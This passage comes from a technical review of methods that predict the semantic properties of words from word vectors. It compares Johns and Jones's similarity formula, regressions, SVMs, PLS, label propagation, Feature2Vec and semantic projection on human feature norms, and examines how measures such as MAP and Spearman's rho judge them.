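The McRae norms also allow a direct test because they have separate entries for the senses of 20 words, such as the hose for water and the hose that people wear. Chronis and colleagues left these words out of training and predicted the properties of each use from the sentence it appeared in. The best methods scored 0.50, on a scale where 1 means all the top-ranked predictions are on the list for the right sense. Chronis and colleagues consider this strong because the best earlier result they cite for McRae properties without context is 0.36, though the two tests are not directly comparable. Distinguishing these two senses of "hose" is much easier than detecting that a knife has become a little more threatening.

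With the McRae norms, the method failed on figurative uses of "fire". The most distinctive properties it assigned to them included "has legs" and "is hard", whereas those for gunfire were sensible, such as "a weapon" and "is loud". The McRae norms cover only concrete nouns, so the function was trained on no abstract meanings and had no suitable properties to assign to them. The Buchanan and Binder norms gave more reasonable results.

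Chronis and colleagues then tested whether a word's grammatical role changes its predicted properties. They took 486 sentences and swapped the subject and object of each, so that "Finally a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" became "Finally a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". In the original sentences, subjects had higher predicted values than objects for Binder dimensions such as having a body and moving like a living thing. Some of these values also fell when the same word moved from subject to object, and some rose when it moved the other way, which suggests that the difference isn't only due to writers choosing animate subjects. People similarly rate invented words as more animate when they are subjects.

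The word's usual character still affects the predicted Binder values, however. A classifier using these values distinguished subjects from objects in 80% of the original cases and 73% of the swapped ones. Another identified whether a word came from an original or a swapped sentence with about 70% accuracy, which would be impossible if position alone determined the values.

Finer differences are harder to interpret. The Buchanan properties "measure", "one" and "unit" scored higher for "a beautiful three days" than for "three beautiful days", as linguists would expect of a phrase in which the days form a single quantity. "Green" and "grow" also scored higher, for no obvious reason. Chronis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain which effects come from the language model and which from the mapping.

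### Later uses of the mapping

Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *semantic-features*, turned the method into a software library and a website. A user types a sentence, picks a word and a layer of BERT or one of two related models, and gets the predicted properties from any of the three norms. They compared "I sent London the letter" with "I sent the letter to London" and found that London's predicted properties were more like a person's in the first sentence. With BERT's layer 8, the predicted value for having human intentions was 0.89 in the first sentence and 0.48 in the second, while the value for being a landmark was 1.83 in the first and 3.43 in the second. Across 450 such pairs, the effect appeared in nearly all layers and was strongest in layers 6 to 9. Ranganathan and colleagues advise against using decoders for this kind of work. In the first sentence, a decoder would compute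 its vector for "London" before reaching "the letter", so the vector could not reflect what was sent.

*Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (Oda, Takamura and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to describe how words change meaning. It trains a mapping from averaged BERT vectors to the Binder dimensions, applies the mapping to each occurrence of a word in American texts from the 1910s and the 2000s, averages the results for each decade, and subtracts the earlier average from the later one. The scores of "plane" for motion and sound rose as it came to mean an aircraft, and "terrific" became more pleasant and less fearful.

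To check the method, Oda and colleagues used 37 words for which people had rated how much each had changed between the nineteenth century and recent decades. The mapped vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.67 with these ratings, compared with 0.65 for the original BERT vectors. The mapping is therefore useful mainly for showing what kind of change took place. Its results still need checking against the texts. For example, it showed "explorer" losing some of its human qualities, largely because people had begun to write about Internet Explorer.

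## How do the methods turn a vector into properties?

The simplest mappings from vectors to properties copy properties from concepts with similar vectors, while others learn which parts of a vector go with which property. Chronis and colleagues found that regression and label propagation can give very different results from the same vectors, so the choice of mapping matters as well as the choice of vector.

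### Copying from similar words

Johns and Jones built their method on a theory by the psychologist Hintzman, who proposed that people learn an unfamiliar word by transferring properties from familiar words that fit the same contexts. The method assumes that words with similar uses stand for things with similar properties. To predict a property of a new concept *e*, it adds up the values that the known concepts *c* have for that property, each weighted by similarity:

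value(*e*) = sum over all *c* of value(*c*) × cos(*c*, *e*)^λ

The exponent λ controls how quickly a known concept's influence falls as its similarity to the new concept decreases. Suppose the new concept is the dog, and the only known concepts are the cat and the truck. Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015) report in *From distributional semantics to feature norms* that 22 of 30 people in the McRae norms listed fur for the cat and 17 listed being a pet. Suppose also that 20 people listed wheels for the truck, and that the vector for "dog" has a cosine of 0.8 with "cat" and 0.2 with "truck".

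| | Weight of "cat" | Weight of "truck" | has fur | a pet | has wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| λ = 5 | 0.328 | 0.0003 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 0.006 |

The weights don't add up to 1, so the results are no longer numbers of people, and only their order is meaningful. The order here is the same for both values of λ, but it may differ with more known concepts. If the norms contained 100 vehicles like the truck, "has wheels" would reach 400 at λ = 1 and rank well above fur for the dog. At λ = 5, the 100 vehicles together would contribute only 0.64.

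Rosenfeld and Erk chose λ from values between 1 and 1,000 by testing each on data they had set aside. At λ = 50, a concept with a cosine of 0.9 counts about 360 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.8. At 1,000, the new concept in effect gets the same list of properties as its nearest neighbour.

If the cat is the only other animal, the dog inherits "meows" whatever the value of λ, because the method applies the same weights to every property. Adding other furry animals raises the total for fur but not for meowing.

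The method also gives nearly every property a value above zero. *Grounded Models of Semantic Representation* (Silberer and Lapata, 2012) shows what it infers for "apple" when the word has no property list of its own. "Is round" gets 0.02, "a fruit" and "is green" each get 0.006, and "has fangs" gets 0.000018, presumably because the word "apple" is slightly similar to the name of a fanged animal. The output is therefore a ranking, and a researcher who wants yes-or-no answers has to choose a cutoff.

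Johns and Jones also proposed a two-step version. The first step uses the formula to estimate properties for a large set of words that have no property lists. The second applies the formula to the new concept, treating those words as additional known concepts. This could help with a word that has no close relatives in the norms but resembles other words that do. However, any errors in the first step's estimates carry over into the second.

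### One equation per property

A regression can treat fur and meowing differently because it has a separate set of weights for each property. For a vector *x* of *d* numbers, it calculates

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₔ*x*ₔ + *b*

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from the training concepts. It assumes that each number in the vector counts for or against the property by a fixed amount, whatever the other numbers are.

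Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights to bring the probability close to 1 for concepts that have the property and close to 0 for the rest. Rosenfeld and Erk report that Gupta and colleagues used logistic regression in 2015 to predict facts about cities and countries, such as latitude, from the vectors of their names.

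A support vector machine (SVM) uses a weighted sum too, but chooses the weights by a different rule. For a yes-or-no property, it looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the concepts that have the property and those that lack it. For graded values, there is a regression version that ignores any error smaller than a set tolerance. Concepts that it already predicts to within that tolerance have no effect on the result. Rosenfeld and Erk write its prediction as

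score = *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + *a*₂*K*(*x*, *x*₂) + … + *a*ₙ*K*(*x*, *x*ₙ) + *b*

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the vectors of the training concepts and *K*, called the kernel, measures how similar two vectors are. This looks much like the formula of Johns and Jones, since both add up contributions from known concepts according to their similarity to the new one. In Johns and Jones's formula, though, each concept's contribution depends on how many people listed the property for it. The SVM learns the coefficients *a* separately for each property, and they can be negative. When it predicts "meows", resemblance to a cat can count in favour and resemblance to a fox can count against.

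The simplest kernel is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. With this kernel, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, so the two equations describe the same kind of model. Rosenfeld and Erk also tried the cosine as a kernel, because it tends to be high for members of the same category, such as cats and dogs, which share many properties. The cosine is the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1, so an SVM with a cosine kernel is still a linear probe on the scaled vectors.

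### Moving the zeros

Norms based on lists are difficult for regression because a property that somebody listed can have nearly the same value as one that nobody listed. In Vinson and Vigliocco's norms, one student in twenty associated "chirp" with wings, which gives a value of 5%. Predicting 0 instead of 5% adds little to the numerical error that a regression minimizes.

Rosenfeld and Erk's remedy, which they call zero-shifting, replaces every 0 with the negative of the dataset's average positive value. If that average were 20%, an unlisted property would have a value of −20%, and the gap between it and the value of wings for "chirp" would grow from 5 points to 25. Zero-shifting is hardly necessary for the General Inquirer dataset, because 88.5% of its positive values are exactly 1.

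They did not shift the zeros for Johns and Jones's method because, they said, negative values would make a weighted sum unusable. Nearly every total would be negative, since each concept without the property would subtract from it, but the ranking of a concept's properties would still make sense. Lowering all the zeros by some amount has exactly the same effect on that ranking as raising all the positive values by the same amount.

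Zero-shifting treats an unlisted property as an absent one. This is correct for "has wheels" and the owl. But where the norms fail to list the owl's legs, the shift moves a false negative even further from the true value, which makes it harder for the regression to fit.

### Everything through a bottleneck

With a separate equation for each property, what a probe learns about feathers is no help in predicting beaks. Most properties in the sparse norms have only a few concepts to learn from, so it would be useful to pool the evidence. Făgărășan and colleagues did this with partial least squares regression (PLS), which predicts all the properties together. It works in three steps:

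1. Compress each word vector into *k* numbers and each property list into another *k* numbers, choosing the two compressions so that their results vary together as strongly as possible across the training concepts.
2. Fit a regression from the compressed word vectors to the compressed property lists.
3. Expand the predicted numbers back into a full list of properties.

The prediction for a word vector *x* is *xP*β*Q*ᵀ, where *P* compresses the vector to *k* numbers, β contains the regression coefficients and *Q*ᵀ expands the result to *m* properties.

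A neural network with one hidden layer also reduces the vector to *k* numbers. It calculates *k* weighted sums of the numbers in *x*, passes each through a function called tanh, which limits it to between −1 and 1, and predicts every property from the results. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that this differs little from PLS. Without the tanh, the network would perform what statisticians call reduced-rank regression, a linear map from vectors to properties whose matrix has a rank of at most *k*. PLS is a linear map with the same restriction, but it derives the *k* numbers from how vectors and properties vary together, while the network starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce its errors.

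The bottleneck reduces the number of weights the model has to learn. A direct linear map from BERT's 768 numbers to the 2,526 McRae properties has about 1.94 million weights. With *k* = 25, there are 768 × 25 weights before the bottleneck and 25 × 2,526 after it, or about 82,000 in all.

All 2,526 predictions then depend on the same 25 numbers. If one of these numbers is high for birds, it can help predict feathers, beaks and wings, and what the model has learned about these properties helps it predict another that is listed for only three birds. The model is likely to miss a property that follows none of the 25 patterns.

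Făgărășan and colleagues set *k* to 50 and trained on 400 McRae concepts. For the sparrow, which was not among them, the top predictions were "a bird", "flies", "has feathers", "has a beak" and "has wings". For the jar, the top predictions included "made of plastic" and "found in kitchens", and the predicted list was closest to the lists for the bucket, the strainer and the pot. They suggest that the norms contain too few distinguishing properties for the model to learn, for example, that jars tend to have lids and buckets don't.

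In this experiment, 18.8% of the properties belonged to no training concept, so the model gave them zero weight and placed them at the end of every ranking. PLS also produces predictions for any word vector, even for kinds of words that the McRae norms do not cover. When Făgărășan and colleagues applied the mapping to "love", which is one such word, the top predictions were "an animal", "made of metal" and "is sharp".

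If *k* is too low, the model cannot distinguish enough patterns, and if it is too high, the model begins to memorise the training concepts. Herasimchyk and colleagues chose the value with the lowest squared error on test concepts, which was 25 for the McRae norms, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder. They report that earlier studies typically used between 50 and 300, and that PLS seemed better than a neural network in those studies mainly because of poor settings.

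Measures based on rankings can hide this overfitting. *Feature2Vec* tried PLS on the McRae norms with *k* = 50 and *k* = 120, and preferred the larger value. The increase raised the share of correct properties from 50% to 69% for training concepts, but only from 31.7% to 33.0% for test concepts. Most of the gain from the extra dimensions was therefore specific to the training set.

### Passing properties from word to word

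Label propagation also copies properties from similar words, but does so repeatedly. It links similar words in a graph and spreads the properties along the links until the values stop changing. If the links had the weights that Johns and Jones use, a single round would be the same as their method.

Rosenfeld and Erk link each word only to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours by cosine. In the simplest version, every link has a weight of 1. They also combine several graphs, for example with 1, 5 and 10 neighbours, so that nearer words count for more. If each graph has half the weight of the one before, the nearest word gets a weight of 1, the next four get 0.43 each, and the five after that get 0.14 each. The graph includes thousands of ordinary words that have no property lists but can connect a new word to known ones. Rosenfeld and Erk compare this to being handed a strange tool, which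 you may not be able to relate to any tool you know until somebody shows you others that fall in between.

The particular algorithm they use is modified adsorption, which Talukdar and Crammer (2009), in *New Regularized Algorithms for Transductive Learning*, developed from a method for tasks such as recommending YouTube videos. The original method can be understood as a random walk over the graph. At each word, the walk does one of three things:

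- "Inject": stop, and return the word's known properties.
- "Continue": move on to one of the word's neighbours.
- "Abandon": give up, and return no properties.

A word's predicted value for a property is the average of what many such walks would return. The probabilities of the three actions depend on the word. A word without a property list cannot inject. If it has ten equally strong links, Talukdar and Crammer's formula gives it a 28% chance of continuing and a 72% chance of abandoning. With a single link, the chance of continuing is 63%. This limits the spread of properties through words with many links, because their neighbours are less informative about them. A word that has a property list and ten equally strong links has an 80% chance of injecting and otherwise continues.

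Talukdar and Crammer proved that the original algorithm does not minimise any well-behaved loss function, so they designed one that does. For a single property, with *v*(*w*) as the predicted value for word *w*, the loss adds up three terms:

- μ₁ × *p*(inject) × (*v*(*w*) − known value)², for every word with a property list
- μ₂ × *p*(continue) × link weight × (*v*(*w*) − *v*(*u*))², for every pair of linked words *w* and *u*
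- μ₃ × *v*(*w*)², for every word

The first term keeps the predictions for known words close to their recorded values. The second gives linked words similar predictions. The third pulls every prediction towards 0, so a word far from all the known ones is predicted to have almost no properties. A separate "don't know" label takes a higher value at words where the walk is likely to be abandoned. The researcher sets the three μs, which weight the terms.

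To find the solution, the algorithm repeatedly replaces each word's value with a weighted average of its known value, its neighbours' current values and 0. Suppose "cat" has a fixed value of 22 for "has fur", "dog" is linked to "cat" and "puppy", and "puppy" is linked only to "dog". Let each link count as 1 and the pull towards 0 as 0.5. The values then settle at 12 for "dog" and 8 for "puppy":

- dog = (22 + 8) / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 12
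- puppy = 12 / (1 + 0.5) = 8

"Puppy" gets a value above 0 for fur even though it has no direct link to "cat". Without the pull towards 0, both words would end up at 22, and so would any other word connected to them, however remotely, unless a known word with a different value intervened. Talukdar and Crammer show that the values always settle if μ₃ is above 0.

Label propagation uses the same graph for every property. Fur, meowing and having four legs all spread along the same links, so the method, like Johns and Jones's formula, can't separate them for the dog. This may also explain why label propagation did so badly on single uses of a word in the tests by Chronis and colleagues. If the vectors for two uses have the same nearest neighbours, the uses receive the same properties, even if their vectors differ in other ways.

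### Giving each property a vector

Feature2Vec places the properties in the same space as the words. It borrows its training procedure from Word2vec, but leaves the word vectors fixed and learns a vector for each property instead, starting from random numbers. For a word vector *w* and a property vector *p*, training tries to maximise

sum of log σ(*p* · *w*) over listed pairs + sum of log σ(−*p* · *w*) over random pairs

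where *p* · *w* is the inner product and σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. The first sum pulls "has wings" towards the words for things with wings. The second pushes properties away from words they probably don't belong to. For each listed pair the program draws 20 random properties as negative examples, with a twentieth of the usual weight each, and it draws new ones after every pass through the data.

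Feature2Vec predicts the properties of a new word by ranking all the property vectors by their cosine similarity to the word's vector. For "kingfisher", the top five properties were that it has wings, flies, has a beak, has feathers and is a bird.

Feature2Vec is very close to logistic regression, although it looks quite different from a probe. The word vectors stay fixed and each property has its own weights, so the vector for "has wings" is the set of weights of a logistic regression for that property, without the constant *b* and with randomly chosen negative examples. The final ranking uses the cosine, which also discards the length of the property vector.

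Because it scores each property separately, the list can contradict itself. For "dragon", which is not in the norms, the ten best properties include both "is big/large" and "is small". Both properties are common among animals, so their vectors may well point towards animal words.

Putting properties in the word space also lets us build a word's vector from its properties. *Feature2Vec* suggests building a vector for "unicorn" by averaging the vectors for all the properties of a horse, plus those for being white, having a horn and being fantastical.

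### From small to large

All the methods so far need property norms to learn from. Semantic projection needs only a few well-chosen adjectives. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, start by subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large":

size = large − small

The result is a direction in the word space. The inner product of this direction with the vector for "horse" gives the horse's position on a scale of size. The same scale can also rank cities or mythological creatures. Other pairs of opposites give scales for properties such as danger, speed and cost. A dolphin and an alligator can be close together on the size scale and far apart on the danger scale, whereas the cosine between their vectors gives only one overall measure of similarity.

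The subtraction matters because it removes what "large" and "small" share, such as being frequent adjectives for physical objects. Suppose their vectors are (5, 1) and (5, −1), where the first number reflects this shared use and the second reflects size, and "elephant" is (1, 1) and "mouse" is (4, −1). On the vector for "large" alone, the elephant scores 5 + 1 = 6 and the mouse scores 20 − 1 = 19, so the mouse comes out larger. Subtracting "small" from "large" leaves (0, 2), on which the elephant scores 2 and the mouse −2. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.06.

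A single pair of adjectives is not very reliable, so Grand and colleagues use three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and average the nine differences between their vectors. *Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, measured how well the directions of these nine differences agree. The cosine between one direction and the average of the other eight was 0.533 on average, an angle of 57 degrees. Directions for different scales were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.095. So "large minus small" and "huge minus tiny" point in recognisably similar directions, but each also contains a lot that is unrelated to size.

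The method isn't fitted to the answers, so a good result cannot come from a probe memorising training concepts. But it assumes that the difference between the vectors for two adjectives, such as "large" and "small", points the same way as the difference between the vectors for large and small things. It also requires a property with two opposite ends that people regularly name. Size and danger suit it well, but "has wings" doesn't because people seldom have reason to call anything wingless.

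### What similarity alone cannot detect

Johns and Jones's formula and label propagation use a word's vector only to find similar words. Logistic regression, SVMs, PLS, neural networks, Feature2Vec and semantic projection can all give weight to a particular direction in the vector, even if it has little effect on overall similarity. An artificial example makes the difference clear. Suppose each vector has three numbers, the first high for animals, the second high for kitchen tools and the third recording danger:

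| Concept | Vector | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| tiger | (3, 0, 1) | yes (known) |
| zebra | (3, 0, 0) | no (known) |
| spoon | (0, 3, 0) | no (known) |
| knife | (0, 3, 1) | to be predicted |
| giraffe | (3, 0, 0) | to be predicted |

The tiger is the only known dangerous thing, so Johns and Jones's formula scores each new concept's danger by its similarity to the tiger. With λ = 1, the knife scores 0.10 and the giraffe 0.95. Raising λ to 5 makes the result worse, with 0.00001 for the knife and 0.77 for the giraffe. Label propagation with one neighbour per word would link the knife to the spoon and label the knife harmless. The third number contains the information about danger, but these methods cannot give it extra weight.

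A linear method can find a direction for a single property, such as danger. The tiger and the zebra differ only in the third number, so subtracting the zebra's vector from the tiger's gives (0, 0, 1), a direction for danger. The inner product with this direction is 1 for the knife and 0 for the giraffe. In an SVM, this subtraction would correspond to a coefficient of 1 for the tiger and −1 for the zebra. Semantic projection similarly subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large", but the researcher chooses the pair.

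Similarity is enough to predict a property such as having feathers, because the words most similar to a bird's name are usually the names of other birds. It fails for properties like danger, which distinguish some animals from other animals and some tools from other tools. PLS can detect danger only if one of its *k* numbers can represent it. When *k* is very small, the numbers may all represent the difference between animals and tools instead, because that difference helps predict many more properties.

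Linear methods also can't let the effect of one number in a vector depend on the others. For example, an animal that one person can ride has to be fairly large, while a vehicle that one person can ride has to be fairly small. If a vector had one number for size and others for the kind of thing, a linear probe would have to count size either for or against being rideable, for animals and vehicles alike. A network with a hidden layer could in principle learn to treat size differently for each, given enough examples.

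A linear method may also fail to find the right direction even when it exists. Without the zebra in the training set, the first number in the vector would separate the tiger from the spoon as well as the third does. A probe that put all its weight on the first number would fit the training data perfectly but wrongly predict that giraffes are dangerous and knives are not.

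## Which method is most accurate, and by which measure?

Which method is most accurate depends on the dataset and the measure. On the McRae norms, the best form of label propagation beats the best form of partial least squares (PLS) by 2% on one common measure and by a factor of more than three on another. Much of the larger gap comes from how that measure treats zeros.

### Scoring one ranking

Suppose the norms list five properties for the owl: it is a bird, flies, has feathers, has large eyes and hunts at night. A method ranks every property in the dataset for the owl, with this result:

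| Rank | Predicted property | On the list? | Share correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is a bird | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | has wings | no | |
| 3 | flies | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | has feathers | yes | 3/4 |
| 5–9 | lays eggs, has a beak and three others | no | |
| 10 | has large eyes | yes | 4/10 |
| 50 | hunts at night | yes | 5/50 |

**F1 on the top ten** is calculated from the ten highest-ranked predictions. Four of them are among the owl's five listed properties, so precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.8. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53. A perfect ranking would score 0.67 for this owl, because at most five of the ten predictions can be on the list. For a concept with 13 listed properties, about the average in the McRae norms, the maximum is 0.87.

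*Feature2Vec* avoids this problem by taking only as many predictions as the concept has listed properties. The owl has five listed properties, and three of them are among its top five predictions, which gives 60%. Herasimchyk and colleagues prefer a fixed ten predictions, arguing that scores are hard to compare across concepts when the cutoff varies.

**Average precision** uses the whole ranking. For each listed property, it takes the share of correct predictions from the top of the ranking down to that property, then averages these shares. Here that gives (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.58. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this score over all test concepts. The measure is sensitive to false negatives near the top of the ranking. If somebody had listed wings for the owl, the same predictions would have scored 0.77.

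**Spearman's ρ** compares the order of the predicted values with the order of the recorded ones. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Unlike F1 and average precision, it accounts for how many people listed each property, so for the knife, "a utensil" (19 people) should rank above "a weapon" (11).

**Root mean squared error** (RMSE) measures how far the predicted values are from the recorded ones. It is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences. RMSE suits the Binder ratings, for which Oneata and colleagues use it. On sparse norms, where most values are 0, a method can achieve a small error by predicting 0 for every property. For example, if the six values in the table for "knife" are the only ones above 0 among the 2,526 McRae properties, a program that predicts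 0 for all of them has an RMSE of 0.77, or less than one person out of thirty.

**Neighbourhood accuracy** compares the ten concepts whose recorded property lists are most similar to the list predicted for the owl with the ten most similar to the owl's real list. The score is the share of concepts that appear in both sets. In tests by Herasimchyk and colleagues, PLS on BERT vectors scored 0.37 on the McRae norms and 0.18 on the Buchanan norms. The Buchanan score is a larger multiple of chance, because ten concepts picked at random would score 0.19 on a McRae test set of about 54 concepts and 0.02 on a Buchanan test set of about 444.

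### Across properties or across concepts

A correlation can be computed across the properties of one concept or across the concepts for one property, and the two can give very different results. Suppose people rate three concepts for vision, sound and smell, in that order: the owl gets 5, 3 and 1, the knife 4, 1 and 0, and the train 6, 5 and 2. The average ratings are 5, 3 and 1. A program that predicts these averages for every concept gets the order of the three properties right each time, so its rank correlation within each concept is 1. But it predicts the same sound rating for all three concepts, so its predictions can't be used to rank them by sound.

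Rosenfeld and Erk calculate ρ within each concept and average the results. Herasimchyk and colleagues report a ρ of 0.74 for PLS on the Binder norms, which also seems to be a correlation within concepts. None of their baselines predicts the average ratings, so it is unclear how much of the 0.74 a program could get without using the word. Kozlowski and Boutyline instead correlate the positions of 360 words on one scale at a time, and Tikhomirova and Wulff score each of their 58 measures across words. Testing whether vectors carry information about danger requires a score across words, but a ranking within each concept is more useful for extending the norms to new words.

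Oneata and colleagues also score one property at a time, using F1 on yes-or-no answers. These scores are hard to compare across properties because a common property is easier to guess. In their data, 335 of the 1,854 concepts taste good and 83 lay eggs. Guessing "yes" at random, as often as the property occurs, gives an expected F1 of about 0.18 for tasting good and 0.04 for laying eggs. Subtracting this **expected score** turns an F1 of 0.60 into 0.42 for the first property and 0.56 for the second.

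The correction is incomplete because a program without any knowledge can score higher than random guessing. Answering "yes" for every concept gives an F1 of 0.31 for tasting good, which would leave 0.13 after subtracting 0.18.

### The one systematic comparison

Before Rosenfeld and Erk's comparison, published online in 2022, each study used its own method and often its own dataset, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better method. They gave every method the same word vectors, built from counts of the words within two places of each target word in several large collections of text. They weighted each count by how far it exceeded chance, then compressed each vector to 500 numbers. They chose the narrow window because it favours similar words, like "cat" and "dog", over words that merely occur together.

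The words in each of four datasets were divided into ten parts. Each part served once as the test set, and one of the other nine was used to choose settings such as λ or the number of neighbours. Label propagation and the two-step version of Johns and Jones's method also used 4,161 common words that had no property lists.

Two baselines ignore the test word. "Property frequency" ranks the properties by how many training words have them, and "property sum" ranks them by their total value. The table gives MAP for the main methods, with the highest value in each column in bold. "Cosine" and "linear" refer to the kernel, and "shifted" means the researchers replaced the zeros with a negative number.

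| Method | McRae | Vinson and Vigliocco | General Inquirer | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property frequency | 0.108 | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.303 |
| Johns and Jones, one step | 0.327 | 0.357 | 0.504 | 0.457 |
| Linear PLS | 0.317 | 0.312 | 0.495 | 0.442 |
| Cosine PLS, shifted | 0.353 | 0.370 | 0.571 | 0.501 |
| Linear SVM, shifted | 0.317 | 0.314 | **0.581** | **0.514** |
| Cosine SVM, shifted | 0.345 | 0.359 | 0.545 | 0.482 |
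| Modified adsorption, shifted | **0.361** | **0.392** | 0.547 | 0.470 |

The modified adsorption in this table combines several graphs and gives nearer neighbours more weight. It scores highest on both sets of norms listed, but its lead over cosine PLS on the McRae norms is only 0.008. Johns and Jones's formula, the oldest and simplest method, scores higher there than both linear PLS and the linear SVM. The extra words in their two-step version never raised its score by more than 0.001.

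Shifting the zeros usually helped a little. The one large exception was linear PLS, whose score fell from 0.317 to 0.156 on the McRae norms and from 0.442 to 0.259 on WordNet. Rosenfeld and Erk's general advice to shift the zeros in list-based norms therefore doesn't hold for every method.

Scores in different columns are not comparable. Property frequency reaches 0.303 on WordNet because very general categories, such as "entity" and "physical entity", apply to many of the words. For "pigeon", the linear SVM had an average precision of 0.856 even though it ranked "bird" only thirteenth. Most of the correct answers ranked above "bird" were categories like "organism" and "animal".

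A method can score low on norms built from properties people listed, even when its predictions are sensible. Modified adsorption scored 0.229 for the verb "pedal" in Vinson and Vigliocco's norms. The predictions counted as errors included "ride", "metal" and "child", which the twenty students had not listed. The properties it missed, such as "exercise" and "balance", are no more obviously correct than these.

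Other errors are real and come from how the method works. For "lime", its top ten predicted properties included yellow and red but not green. Rosenfeld and Erk attribute this to the method's reliance on similarity, since "lime" is more similar to the names of other fruits than to words for green things.

### What a zero does to the winner

Rosenfeld and Erk argue that the most accurate method differs between datasets because zeros are more reliable in some than in others. An SVM or a PLS regression learns from the zeros as well as the positive values, so false negatives in the listed norms make it less accurate. For example, the McRae norms give the squirrel and the zebra a tail but not the tiger, and the regression treats the tiger as evidence against tails. Label propagation can partly repair such gaps because a word's value depends on several neighbours, most of which may have the property.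 Learning from zeros helps in the General Inquirer and WordNet datasets, where they are more reliable.

This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ greatly in size. After setting aside words for testing and for choosing settings, Rosenfeld and Erk had about 393 McRae concepts to train on, fewer than the 500 numbers in each vector. For the General Inquirer, they had about 6,800 words. A linear method that learns 500 weights for each property would benefit from the extra data even if the zeros were equally reliable in both datasets. Repeating the comparison on 491 random words from the General Inquirer would help separate the two explanations. If the linear SVM still performed best, the meaning of the zeros would be the more likely reason.

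### Tied zeros and the gap in ρ

Modified adsorption has the highest Spearman's ρ on all four datasets, and the margins are much larger. On the McRae norms, the version with a single graph and shifted zeros scores 0.281, compared with 0.077 for linear PLS. Rosenfeld and Erk take this to mean that modified adsorption is best at predicting how strongly each property applies. But nearly all the recorded values are zero, and ρ treats these as tied.

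Suppose, for example, that a dataset has ten properties, and people list only two of them for the knife, "a utensil" first and "is dangerous" second. The other eight have a value of 0, so they share the average of ranks 3 to 10, which is 6.5. One method, a regression, puts the two listed properties in the right order at the top and gives each of the others a slightly different value. The other method copies the values for the fork, for which people listed only "a utensil", so it gives every other property exactly 0.

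| | Rank of "a utensil" | Rank of "is dangerous" | Ranks of the other eight | ρ | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded values | 1 | 2 | 6.5 each | | |
| Regression | 1 | 2 | 3 to 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Copying from the fork | 1 | 6 | 6 each | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The average precision in the last row assumes that ties are broken at random. The copying method gets a higher ρ than the regression, even though it misses the danger and the regression makes no mistake about the listed properties. The regression's ρ is lower because it ranks the eight absent properties, which are all equal in the norms.

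With thousands of properties, the effect is far stronger. If a concept has *t* zeros among *N* properties, the highest ρ that any prediction without ties can reach is

√(1 − (*t*³ − *t*) / (*N*³ − *N*))

For a McRae concept with 13 listed properties out of 2,526, this is only 0.12. A method that names 13 properties, gets four right and gives exactly 0 to all the others would score about 0.30. The next table applies the formula to the average number of properties per word in each dataset and compares the result with Rosenfeld and Erk's scores.

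| Dataset | Highest ρ without ties | Best SVM or PLS | Johns and Jones, one step | Modified adsorption, one graph, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.13 | 0.089 | 0.114 | 0.281 |
| Vinson and Vigliocco | 0.28 | 0.198 | 0.232 | 0.321 |
| General Inquirer | 0.27 | 0.231 | 0.229 | 0.367 |
| WordNet | 0.09 | 0.070 | 0.130 | 0.313 |

Modified adsorption exceeds the limit on every dataset, which is possible only if many of its predicted values are tied. (This assumes that Rosenfeld and Erk ranked all the properties for each word, as their description suggests.) Label propagation produces ties because it uses the same links for every property. If none of the words that influence "knife" has wheels, a beak or a zip, all three properties get the same value. A regression has separate weights for each property, so it almost never predicts the same value for two of them, apart from properties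 that no training word has. The best regressions reached between 70% and 84% of the highest score possible for them.

The large gap in ρ is therefore poor evidence that modified adsorption is better at judging the strength of a property. Differences between its own versions also fit this reading: on the McRae norms, using several graphs instead of one raises ρ from 0.243 to 0.281 but lowers MAP from 0.361 to 0.343. Rosenfeld and Erk suggest that the additional neighbours add noise to the predicted strengths. Those neighbours would also give more properties small positive values, and so break more of the ties.

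Calculating ρ over the listed properties alone would be a fairer test of strength, since it would show whether a method ranks "a utensil" above "a weapon" for the knife. Another check would be to set all of a regression's small predictions to exactly 0 and see how much its ρ rises. Herasimchyk and colleagues avoid the problem by using rank correlation only for the Binder ratings, not for sparse norms.

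### PLS, neural networks and the choice of *k*

Rosenfeld and Erk did not test a neural network or Feature2Vec. In the tests reported in *Feature2Vec*, the method found 35.3% of the listed properties for new McRae concepts, compared with 33.0% for PLS with 120 dimensions. On the CSLB norms, the figures were 44.3% and 40.7%. Rosenfeld and Erk describe the two methods as performing about equally well.

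Herasimchyk and colleagues blame poor choices of *k*, the size of the bottleneck, for the apparent lead of PLS over neural networks in earlier work. Their tuned values of *k* were the same for both methods, and with them the difference nearly disappeared:

| Norms | *k* | Measure | PLS | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 25 | F1 on the top ten | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Buchanan | 80 | F1 on the top ten | 0.18 | 0.17 |
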